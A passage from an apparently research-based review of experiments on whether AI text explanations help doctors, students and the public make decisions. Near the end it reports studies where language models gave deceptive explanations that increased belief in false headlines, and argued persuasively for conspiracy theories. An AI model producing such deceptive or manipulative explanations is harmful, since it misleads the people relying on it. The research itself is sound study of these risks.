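The experiment tests conversation better than it tests narratives, because people in the language-model group chose their own questions. Two participants could read quite different explanations of the same prediction, and some may never have asked about feature importance. He and colleagues also added this group as a follow-up outside their preregistered plan.

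Feustel, Rach and colleagues held the content more nearly constant in *Evaluating the Reliability of Large Language Model-Generated Explanations in Dialogue-Based XAI*. They took 20 exchanges between users and a system that explained predictions about loans and diabetes. The system had answered with fixed templates, and a language model rewrote the answers from the same information. Five of the 20 answers explained SHAP scores. Twenty raters found the language model's versions more coherent, plausible and useful.

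AI experts rated the language model's versions as less factually correct than the templates, while laypeople rated them as more correct. The ratings are too inconsistent to show whether laypeople mistook good writing for accuracy. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, the experts scored 0.02 for factual correctness, and even the three most consistent laypeople scored only 0.04. The raters also made no decisions about loans or diabetes, so their preference for the language model's wording doesn't show that it would have helped them decide.

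## Whether expertise changes the effect

If narratives help only readers who can check them, the same text should help experts more than beginners. The members of the public who judged moles had little knowledge to check a text against, and reading one made them follow more of the AI's advice, whether it was right or wrong. A doctor may notice that a feature described in the text isn't in the photograph, or may know that it also occurs in a harmless condition. In two large experiments with doctors, text explanations brought no measurable benefit in one and raised accuracy in the other.

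### Primary care physicians and skin disease

Xu and colleagues gave 153 primary care physicians, who had practised for six years on average, a harder task than the one they gave the public. Each physician saw 12 photographs of skin conditions, with no other information about the patients. For each photograph, they typed up to three possible diagnoses, most likely first. Ten of the photographs showed conditions that doctors tend to recognise less well on dark skin: atopic dermatitis (a form of eczema), pityriasis rosea, Lyme disease or a lymphoma of the skin.

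The four displays were the same as in the experiment with the public, and the AI was right on about 79% of the photographs. GPT-4V again wrote the explanations for diagnoses from another model. It received each diagnosis as given, with instructions to state the visible reasons for it as briefly as possible for a reader with basic knowledge of dermatology.

The physicians' first diagnosis was right 11.5% of the time without AI and about 33% of the time with it. At least one of their three diagnoses was right for 16.1% of photographs without AI and about 60% with it. The table shows the gain with each display in percentage points, adjusted for differences between the physicians.

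| Shown with the photograph | First diagnosis right | Any of three right |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction and confidence | +25.8 | +45.0 |
| With a heatmap | +21.6 | +48.8 |
| With similar images | +21.0 | +43.8 |
| With a language model's text | +17.7 | +36.9 |

The preprint emphasises that physicians resisted the AI's mistakes, while Zewe reports that they did best with the prediction alone. That is true of the average results for the first diagnosis, but physicians did best with heatmaps when any of the three diagnoses counted. The gain in first diagnoses was 8.1 points lower with text than with the prediction alone (95% confidence interval from 20.7 points lower to 4.4 points higher). DHInsights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026), a report on the version in *Nature Medicine*, gives the same gains of 17.7 points with text and 25.8 with the prediction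 alone, and notes that the difference is not statistically significant. The evidence shows no advantage for text among physicians, but it doesn't establish that text made them worse.

The published abstract, which appears in a list of Stanford University publications, still includes the claim about resistance. According to the abstract, physicians benefited regardless of the AI's accuracy, but this overstates the result. Nearly all the benefit came when the AI was right. When it was wrong, physicians' accuracy rose by between zero and about two points, depending on the display, and none of these changes was significant.

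It is also hard to tell how well the physicians resisted wrong advice, because they were so rarely right on their own that they had few correct answers to give up. With hundreds of possible diagnoses, physicians can follow a lot of bad advice without becoming less accurate, by replacing their own wrong diagnoses with the AI's wrong ones. With moles, there were only two possible answers, so everyone who switched to a wrong prediction lost a correct answer.

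The physicians also failed to use much of the AI's good advice. The AI was right on about 79% of the photographs, so copying every prediction would have more than doubled their score. Compared with physicians who saw only the prediction, those who read the text gained 10 points less when the AI was right and did about 3 points better when it was wrong. Neither difference was significant, but if both are real, the text made physicians more sceptical of the AI in general, the opposite of its effect on the public.

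In practice, some scepticism would be sensible. The researchers chose photographs that raised the AI's accuracy to 79%, but its balanced accuracy for the four main conditions was only about 48% on its full set of test images.

Text explanations may have helped physicians judge whether their own answers were right. Among physicians who read them, confidence and accuracy had a correlation of 0.49, compared with 0.08 among those working without AI (0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one). Physicians who can better judge their own accuracy might know when to ask a dermatologist, which would be useful even if their diagnoses were no better. But at most about 40 physicians saw each display, so this result needs to be replicated.

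### Medical students on the same task

The public and the physicians did different tasks, so comparing them can't separate the effect of expertise from that of task difficulty. Xu and colleagues therefore gave the physicians' task to 320 medical students. They report that the students relied on the AI more than the physicians did, whether the AI was right or wrong.

The study's main evidence is the share of "deferential" participants, who answered correctly only on photographs where the AI was also right. This share was 6.7 percentage points lower among physicians than among students (confidence interval 0.4 to 13.0 points). It was 7.3 points lower among people who knew more about skin disease than among those who knew less.

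The measure reflects lack of skill as well as deference. Each person saw only two or three photographs on which the AI was wrong. A physician who ignored the AI and got 11.5% of diagnoses right would misdiagnose both of two such photographs 78% of the time (0.885²), and would then count as deferential. A more skilled physician would be less likely to misdiagnose both, so experts would appear less deferential even if they followed the AI just as often.

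The same problem affects another of the study's findings. Before seeing the AI's advice, deferential members of the public were right 65.8% of the time, compared with 72.5% for the others. Among physicians, the gap was about 19 points. Xu and colleagues conclude that the people who most need help are also the easiest to mislead. That may be true, but some of the gap would appear even if weaker and stronger participants reacted to advice identically.

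The student comparison also combines all four displays, so it is evidence about reliance on AI in general and doesn't show that text in particular misled the students.

### Deciding before or after seeing the advice

Xu and colleagues also randomized when participants, both doctors and members of the public, saw the AI's advice. Some participants decided first, then saw the advice and decided again. Others saw the advice from the start, decided, and then reconsidered their decision with the advice hidden.

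Whether the advice came first made no significant difference to final accuracy. The two orders differed by 0.5 percentage points among the public and 2 points among physicians. Among the public, the share of deferential people averaged 8.4 points higher when the advice came first, but the difference was not significant for any display.

Among physicians, the largest increase was with text, where seeing the advice first raised the deferential share by 19 points. But dividing 153 physicians among four displays and two orders leaves about 19 in each combination, so the difference amounts to three or four people, on a measure that chance and skill both affect.

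The preprint's abstract says that showing the advice first led to worse outcomes in both groups when the AI was wrong. The published abstract says only that it "may lead to stronger anchoring bias", which fits the results better. Columbia University's account makes a stronger claim than either abstract, that the order mattered almost as much as who was reading.

The order still matters for interpreting the physicians' resistance to mistakes, because Xu and colleagues describe that resistance as a finding about physicians who decided first. The experiment doesn't show whether physicians would resist a wrong diagnosis with a plausible text if the advice were on the screen from the start. The 19-point difference, though weak, is a reason to test this.

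### Radiologists with step-by-step explanations

The most favourable result for narratives among experts comes from *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (2026), by Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues. They recruited 101 American radiologists, who averaged 13.6 years of medical experience. Each diagnosed 20 cases from a series of teaching puzzles in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, for a total of 2,020 diagnoses. Each case had a short description of the patient and one or two CT or MRI images, and the radiologists wrote their diagnoses in their own words.

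The researchers randomly assigned each radiologist to one of four groups. One group worked without AI, and the other three received GPT-4's advice as a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with a brief comment on each, or one diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

| Advice | Radiologists | Average length | GPT-4's own accuracy | Gain over no AI, in points (95% interval) |
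|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24 | – | – | – |
| Diagnosis alone | 24 | 63 words | 75% | 5.0 (−1.8 to 11.8) |
| Five possible diagnoses | 30 | 209 words | 65% for the first, 80% for any | 2.5 (−4.0 to 9.0) |
| Step-by-step explanation | 23 | 189 words | 80% | 12.2 (5.3 to 19.2) |

The 12.2-point gain includes the value of the diagnosis itself. Step-by-step explanations had a 7.2-point advantage over the diagnosis alone (95% interval 0.3 to 14.2, p = .040).

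Even this comparison is more between long and short explanations than between an explanation and none, because the "diagnosis alone" answers averaged 63 words and often contained some reasoning. One patient was a 59-year-old woman with a painful eye that had been blind for years, a mass behind it, and further masses in her liver. The short answer mentioned these findings and diagnosed metastatic cancer, possibly from a melanoma of the eye. The step-by-step answer went through her history, scans and symptoms under separate headings and diagnosed metastatic melanoma of the eye.

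GPT-4 was also right more often when it reasoned step by step (80% of the time instead of 75%), so a radiologist who simply followed its advice would have got one more case in 20 right. Spitzer and colleagues tried several times to account for this and other differences between the groups.

- When they adjusted for whether each diagnosis and explanation was correct, step-by-step explanations kept a significant advantage over the diagnosis alone (p = .016).
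- When they kept only cases where GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were correct in every format or wrong in every format, the advantage was no longer significant. Accuracy was 94.0% with step-by-step explanations, 89.6% with the diagnosis alone and 95.8% with the list. This check drops the cases in which the format could have made the most difference.
- When they adjusted for the length of the advice, the length of the radiologists' answers and the time taken, the advantage shrank to 2.5 points. But length is part of what distinguishes a full explanation from a short one, so this adjustment may remove some of the real effect.
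- When they adjusted for the radiologists' experience and skills, they report an advantage of 7.0 points that just misses significance (p = .081). They print the same figures for a comparison with the group without AI, so at least one of the two is a mistake.

A benefit from the longer explanation is likely, then, but its size is uncertain.

### What the radiologists did when GPT-4 was wrong

Spitzer and colleagues attribute the benefit to better checking, arguing that visible reasoning lets a doctor compare each step with what she knows and reject a flawed diagnosis. LMU München's press release about the study, *Medizinische Diagnosen*, also says that step-by-step explanations helped doctors recognise errors. The researchers recorded how often the radiologists' diagnosis matched GPT-4's, so this claim can be tested.

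| GPT-4's diagnosis | GPT-4's explanation | Followed: diagnosis alone | Followed: first of five diagnoses | Followed: step by step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 90.1% | 87.7% | 90.8% |
| Right | Wrong | 81.2% | 75.0% | 94.0% |
| Wrong | Right | 25.0% | 63.3% | no such cases |
| Wrong | Wrong | 30.6% | 80.0% | 30.4% |

Radiologists who read step-by-step explanations followed wrong diagnoses much less often than those who saw five diagnoses, but about as often as those who saw a single diagnosis with no explanation (30.4% against 30.6%).

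At least 5 of the 7.2 points gained came from cases where GPT-4 was right, partly because it was right more often and partly because radiologists accepted more of its correct diagnoses. With step-by-step reasoning, GPT-4 was right in 80% of cases and radiologists followed at least 90.8% of those diagnoses, which contributed at least 72.6 points to their accuracy. With the diagnosis alone, GPT-4 was right in 75% of cases and radiologists followed at most 90.1% of those diagnoses, which contributed at most 67.6 points.

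They accepted correct diagnoses even when the reasoning contained errors, which the persuasion view can explain at least as well as the checking view. But the persuasion view also predicts that they would follow more wrong diagnoses, and they didn't. GPT-4 was wrong on only four cases in the step-by-step group, so a moderate effect in either direction could have gone unnoticed.

The list of five diagnoses did surprisingly badly, considering that doctors learn to compare several possible diagnoses. When the first diagnosis on the list was wrong, radiologists still gave it as their answer 63% to 80% of the time. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five looks complete, so readers stop searching for other diagnoses. The right diagnosis was missing from the list in a fifth of the cases. These omissions may explain why comments on several options helped with the LSAT and not here, since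 the printed answers to an LSAT question always include the right one.

None of the formats produced complementary performance, because GPT-4 on its own was more accurate than every group of radiologists.

In the experiment, greater expertise among radiologists did not noticeably increase the value of an explanation. On cases from their own subspecialty, radiologists gained 13.0 points over no AI with step-by-step explanations and 7.9 points with the diagnosis alone, so the explanation added about 5 points. It added 7.2 points for all radiologists on all cases. The pattern was broadly similar for radiologists with more and less than 12 years in the field.

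### Why the two experiments may differ

The two experiments conflict less than their headline results suggest. Text changed the physicians' gain by between −20.7 and +4.4 points compared with the prediction alone, and step-by-step reasoning changed the radiologists' accuracy by between +0.3 and +14.2 points. A benefit of two or three points would fit both experiments, though the true effects could differ for several reasons.

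One difference is what a doctor could check in the text. GPT-4V's notes on skin conditions described features of a single photograph, such as colour or shape, which many rashes share. GPT-4's reasoning about the scans also drew on the written case, so a radiologist could compare it with the patient's age, symptoms and history. The diagnosis for the woman with the blind eye was right, but one heading read "Pathological Confirmation", although the case said only that surgeons had removed the eye to obtain tissue and did not give the result. A careful reader could spot that error by rereading the case.

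The texts also differed in that GPT-4V justified another model's diagnoses, while GPT-4 explained its own. GPT-4's explanations could therefore be more faithful, though Spitzer and colleagues acknowledge that such explanations often aren't.

The AI's accuracy can't explain much, because it was about 79% for the physicians and 75% to 80% for the radiologists with a single diagnosis. The doctors' own accuracy differed far more. Without help, the physicians were right 11.5% of the time and the radiologists in roughly 60% to 68% of cases, judging from the figures for the radiologists. A primary care physician may know a great deal about medicine but be unable to tell whether a patch of skin shows pityriasis rosea. Under the checking view, the relevant expertise is the ability to judge the particular claim, and many of the physicians were closer to beginners than to experts at that.

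It may also have mattered whether doctors decided before seeing the advice. The physicians who resisted wrong advice had already given an answer, while the radiologists gave only one diagnosis per case. Spitzer and colleagues cite earlier research in which suggestions improved diagnoses when doctors saw them before forming a first idea but had little effect afterwards. If that holds here, deciding first would protect doctors from some bad advice but also keep them from benefiting from some good advice.

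Other experiments with medical professionals suggest that training is not a reliable defence against wrong advice. A biased model made the hospital clinicians in Jabbour's study much less accurate, and the doctors and students in Kayser's study followed more wrong advice with text explanations alone than with a heatmap. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, dermatologists did slightly better with explanations than with predictions alone. But *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* reports that explanations of this kind also made dermatologists more confident and more trusting, so even specialists may become more confident than their accuracy justifies.

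### Experts outside medicine

There is little evidence about how narrative explanations affect professionals in other fields. In the LMU München press release, Stefan Feuerriegel, one of the researchers, argues that the lessons from radiology apply to everyday and professional decisions generally. The experiment tested only radiologists, so his claim is a conjecture.

The three fraud analysts who judged card payments were experts, but they saw lists of features rather than narratives. The volunteers and staff who screened health proposals for MIT Solve read narratives, and some were experts. The narratives did not improve the group's decisions, but many of those decisions depended on personal judgement. Loan officers, engineers and lawyers often have specialist knowledge and a file of facts to compare with an AI's reasons. The radiology results suggest that such readers might benefit from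 a narrative, but testing this would require an experiment with them that includes a group shown only the prediction.

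## Whether readers respond to a narrative's content or to its presence

When GPT-4's diagnosis was right, the radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning followed the diagnosis about as often whether or not the reasoning contained mistakes. They may have recognised a correct diagnosis, but they may also have reacted to being given an explanation, whatever its content. More accurate and informative narratives should lead to better decisions if readers weigh the reasons, but improving the narratives will achieve little if readers respond in much the same way to any fluent text.

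### Explanations without information

Langer, Blank and Chanowitz (1978) found that people are more willing to grant a small request when it comes with a reason, even an empty one such as "because I have to make copies" from someone asking to use a photocopier. For larger requests, people consider more carefully whether the reason is good. The psychologists called empty reasons placebic, after the placebo pill. A placebic explanation of an AI's prediction is text that looks like an explanation but contains no relevant information about the case. For Lena, it might read: "The model predicts that Lena will fail because her record points to a low chance of passing."

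*Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025) compared placebic and informative explanations in a chess lesson. An AI agent suggested a move whenever any of the 108 crowd workers went wrong in a practice puzzle. One group saw only the move. Another also saw a placebic explanation, such as "This move is the most advantageous", which the suggestion already implied. A third group saw an informative explanation they could use again, such as "This forks the king and rook with your pawn". Everyone then solved new puzzles without help.

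*Beyond Satisfaction* (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025) reports a similar experiment by the same researchers, in which 189 people chose the best ages for claiming Social Security, the American public pension. A placebic explanation was that claiming at 70 would pay the most. An informative one added that a person with a long life ahead should claim later to get larger monthly payments.

| Explanations during practice | Chess score in practice | Chess score in the test | Pension error in the test |
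|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.119 | 0.110 | 2.87 years |
| Placebic | 0.130 | 0.102 | 3.05 years |
| Informative | 0.126 | 0.129 | 2.52 years |

(A higher chess score means that people solved the puzzle in fewer moves and less time.)

In both tests, people who had read informative explanations did significantly better than those who had read placebic ones. Their advantage over people with no explanations was not significant for chess or for pension errors, although they earned significantly larger bonuses in the pension test. The chess results come from only 70 people.

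People were about equally satisfied with the agent whether its explanations were placebic or informative, so a satisfaction survey would not have shown the difference in what they learned. Shymanski and colleagues had also expected people to be more satisfied with placebic explanations than with none, but in neither experiment were they.

In both experiments, people took the test without the AI's advice, so the results measure learning. Other experiments that Shymanski and colleagues review looked at reactions to the advice itself, with mixed results. In a small experiment by Eiband and colleagues, placebic explanations raised trust in a nutrition app as much as real ones did. Pias and colleagues found that people agreed with an AI much more often when given placebic explanations than when given none. Liu found that placebic explanations raised trust only when people thought a human had written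 them.

### Narratives swapped between cases

Lukassen and colleagues applied the placebo test to narratives written from SHAP values, as one of five tests of whether such narratives are useful.

The readers in these tests were language models, not people. The researchers call them judges, and used GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, which had also written the narratives. The researchers told them to answer as someone with a limited background in statistics and machine learning.

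The results can therefore show whether a narrative adds anything for a reader that handles numbers and prose equally well, but not whether it helps people who struggle with a table of scores, which is the main benefit supporters of narratives expect. Lukassen and colleagues suspect that the problems they found would be worse with people, who may be more easily swayed by fluent writing. That is possible, but people also have more to gain from readable text.

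The forecasting model predicted a French household's weekly electricity use from the previous seven weeks' use, the time of year and the number of public holidays. Its forecasts were off by about 21 kilowatt-hours on average, compared with typical weekly use of about 177. The two language models each wrote a narrative for each of 60 weeks. Judges without a narrative still saw the SHAP values, so the comparisons below measure the effect of adding a narrative to those values rather than to a prediction alone.

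| Judge's task | Judgments | Right without narrative | Right with narrative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate the size of the forecast's error | 720 | 41.7% | 39.2% |
| The same task, with swapped narratives as a third condition | 600 | 45.0% | 47.9% |
| Say how the forecast would change if three inputs changed | 360 | 53.3% | 57.9% |
| Estimate the error after studying five solved examples | 330 | 36.4% | 40.5% |
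| Say whether a forecast is reliable, normal inputs | 360 | 95.0% | 98.3% |
| Say whether a forecast is reliable, corrupted inputs | 360 | 30.0% | 15.0% |

None of the differences in the first four rows was significant. The small drop in the first row comes from answers in the wrong format, which counted as mistakes and were more common with narratives. The judges' correctly formatted answers were right 46.7% of the time without a narrative and 46.5% with one.

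The tasks also gave narratives little chance to help. In the three tests about the size of the error, judges chose between four ranges, and nearly half the forecasts fell in the 5% to 15% range. Judges would have been right more often in every row if they had always chosen that range, but their instructions discouraged them from choosing a safe middle answer. The inputs and scores evidently contained little information about how wrong a particular forecast was, so a narrative written from them could hardly contain more.

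In the swap test, judges saw no narrative, the narrative for the week in question, or one written for a different week. A reader who relies on the content should do worse with the wrong narrative than with the right one.

| Text shown | Accuracy | Confidence, from 1 to 5 | DeepSeek-R1's confidence | GPT-4o's confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.0% | 3.81 | 3.62 | 4.00 |
| Narrative for this week | 47.9% | 3.95 | 3.90 | 4.00 |
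| Narrative for another week | 45.8% | 3.90 | 3.71 | 4.09 |

Lukassen and colleagues conclude that the presence of text, not its content, raised confidence. The evidence for this is weak. The right narrative raised confidence significantly, while the rise with the wrong one just missed significance (p = .051). The difference between the two was not significant either (p = .12), but that doesn't show they had the same effect. Averaging also obscures a difference between the judges. DeepSeek-R1's confidence rose about three times as much with the right narrative as with the wrong one, as we would expect if content matters, while GPT-4o's rose only with the wrong one.

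The swapped narratives also contained information that applied to other weeks. The researchers' sample narrative gives the model's usual error, describes its reliability as "reasonably solid" and includes advice to trust the forecast within a margin, all of which would be just as relevant in a narrative for another week. A judge that became more confident after reading a swapped narrative could have been responding to its content.

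The accuracy results are also too uncertain to establish that narratives have no effect. The researchers counted two conditions as practically equal if there was at least a 95% probability that they differed by less than about five percentage points. That probability was only 43% for the right narrative against the wrong one, and 35% for the right narrative against none. The narratives may have helped or harmed accuracy by more than about five points.

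### Narratives about corrupted data

For the last test, Lukassen and colleagues replaced the household's past electricity use with extreme values, very low in the cold months and very high in the warm ones. They reran the forecasting model on these inputs, recalculated the SHAP values and had the language models write new narratives. The judges then had to say whether each forecast was reliable.

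The models recognised 30% of the corrupted forecasts as unreliable without narratives, but only 15% with them. This was the only clear effect on accuracy in the five tests. It came mostly from DeepSeek-R1, whose detection rate fell from 55% to 29%. GPT-4o hardly ever called a forecast unreliable, and its rate fell from 5% to 1%.

Narratives also made judges 3.3 points more likely to accept normal forecasts, though that rise could be due to chance. If it is real, narratives would lower average accuracy only when more than about 18% of inputs were corrupted, because above that level the 15-point loss on corrupted inputs outweighs the 3.3-point gain on normal ones. Below that level, a developer who looked only at average accuracy would see an improvement, even though judges were catching half as many bad forecasts.

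This result fits the placebo account less well than it may seem. The researchers' explanation is that the narratives made strange inputs sound sensible, which would be an effect of the text's content. They didn't test swapped narratives here, so they couldn't separate the effect of content from the effect of having any text at all. The narratives accurately described the scores for the corrupted data, so a program that checks the text against the SHAP table would probably have passed them. Lukassen and colleagues suggest giving readers a separate warning about unusual inputs before they see the narrative.

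### Longer explanations and expressions of doubt

Experiments give some support to the idea that people find longer text more convincing. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) showed 301 Americans exam and trivia questions, each with a language model's answer and explanation. Participants estimated the chance that the answer was right. Few were likely to know the answers to the exam questions, so participants had to judge those mainly from the text.

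Some participants saw explanations of three different lengths. Longer explanations made people more confident in the answer, even when the extra length did not improve its accuracy. Readers who gain confidence in this way will trust a wordy model too much.

The researchers also varied how certain the explanations sounded. A language model assigns a probability to its own answer, which users don't normally see. When explanations opened with doubtful wording for low probabilities and confident wording for high ones, people estimated the model's accuracy more closely and were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. People's confidence in the answers therefore depended on the explanation's content as well as its length, and the content that helped was information they didn't already have. Displaying the model's confidence directly might provide the same information without any prose.

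### Honest and deceptive explanations

If only the presence of an explanation mattered, its logic should make no difference. Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs*, with 589 people and explanations written by GPT-3. The main results come from a task in which participants rated news headlines from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true), saw an AI's verdict and could then revise their rating. Some saw only the verdict, "true" or "false", and others also saw an explanation. The verdicts were honest for some headlines and deceptive for others.

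A deceptive label alone raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points and lowered belief in true ones by 1.72. Adding a deceptive explanation raised belief in false headlines by another 0.32 points and lowered belief in true ones by another 0.72, increasing both effects by more than 40%. People who said they knew more about the topic were no better protected, and deceptive explanations made them more likely to believe false headlines.

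In an unplanned comparison, Danry and colleagues also found that deceptive explanations changed people's ratings more than honest ones did. This difference may have little to do with the texts, because deceptive explanations have more room to move ratings if people start out closer to the truth than to the opposite. For example, someone who already rates a true headline 4 on a scale of 1 to 5 can move up by only one point after an honest explanation, but down by three after a deceptive one.

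In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) avoided much of this problem by choosing conspiracy theories that participants were unsure about. In four experiments, 3,996 Americans discussed such a theory with a language model that argued for or against it. The researchers conclude that people are not inherently less susceptible to a misleading AI than to an informative one, although large changes in belief were more common when the model argued against the theory. When they instructed the model to use only accurate information, it became far less effective at promoting conspiracies, so its persuasiveness depended heavily on what it was allowed to claim. However, these were conversations, and a short note about a prediction gives a reader less to respond to.

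The role of logic in the headline experiment is harder to interpret. Danry and colleagues called an explanation logically valid if its truth would guarantee that the label was right. Suppose an AI labels as true the claim that vaccine production is the main cause of climate change, and explains that vaccine factories emit carbon dioxide. This explanation is logically invalid, because the factories can emit carbon dioxide without being the main cause.

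For false headlines, invalid deceptive explanations led to belief ratings 0.35 points lower than valid ones did, so people were harder to fool. For true headlines, which the AI had labelled false, belief was also 0.31 points lower with invalid explanations. This difference was not significant, but its direction suggests that people were easier to fool. Invalid logic may make people doubt a headline whether the AI's explanation supports or disputes it. The experiment used only 28 deceptive explanations of headlines, so a few unusual texts could have strongly influenced both results.

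### How far the placebo account goes

Some decision experiments are consistent with readers responding either to an explanation's content or only to its presence. In *AI Transparency Paradox* (Khanna, Wang and colleagues), 257 medical students made 3,855 diagnoses with an AI's advice. Explanations raised their accuracy by 4.3 percentage points when the advice was right and lowered it by 4.6 when it was wrong. This pattern would appear whether students ignored the content or read it carefully and found a plausible argument for each diagnosis, including the wrong ones.

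The fraud analysts are a better example because their decisions were about as accurate with fake explanations as with real ones. But the real explanations had not helped them, so the fake ones had no benefit to reproduce.

The strongest evidence against the placebo account comes from experiments that gave every participant text to help them and varied only its content. ChatGPT-5's comments on every answer option in LSAT questions helped students far more than shorter explanations written by people, and findings about toxic conversations helped only when they were chosen to add to the recommendation. Explanation quality also affected how accurately doctors and students read chest X-rays, though the effect was less clear when they had only text.

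These differences are hard to explain if readers respond only to the presence of text. The placebo account fits satisfaction and confidence better, since people can be as pleased with an empty explanation as with a useful one, and more confident after a longer one. Making a narrative longer or more fluent is therefore unlikely to improve decisions. An honest statement of doubt, or a comment on the answers the AI rejected, is more likely to help.
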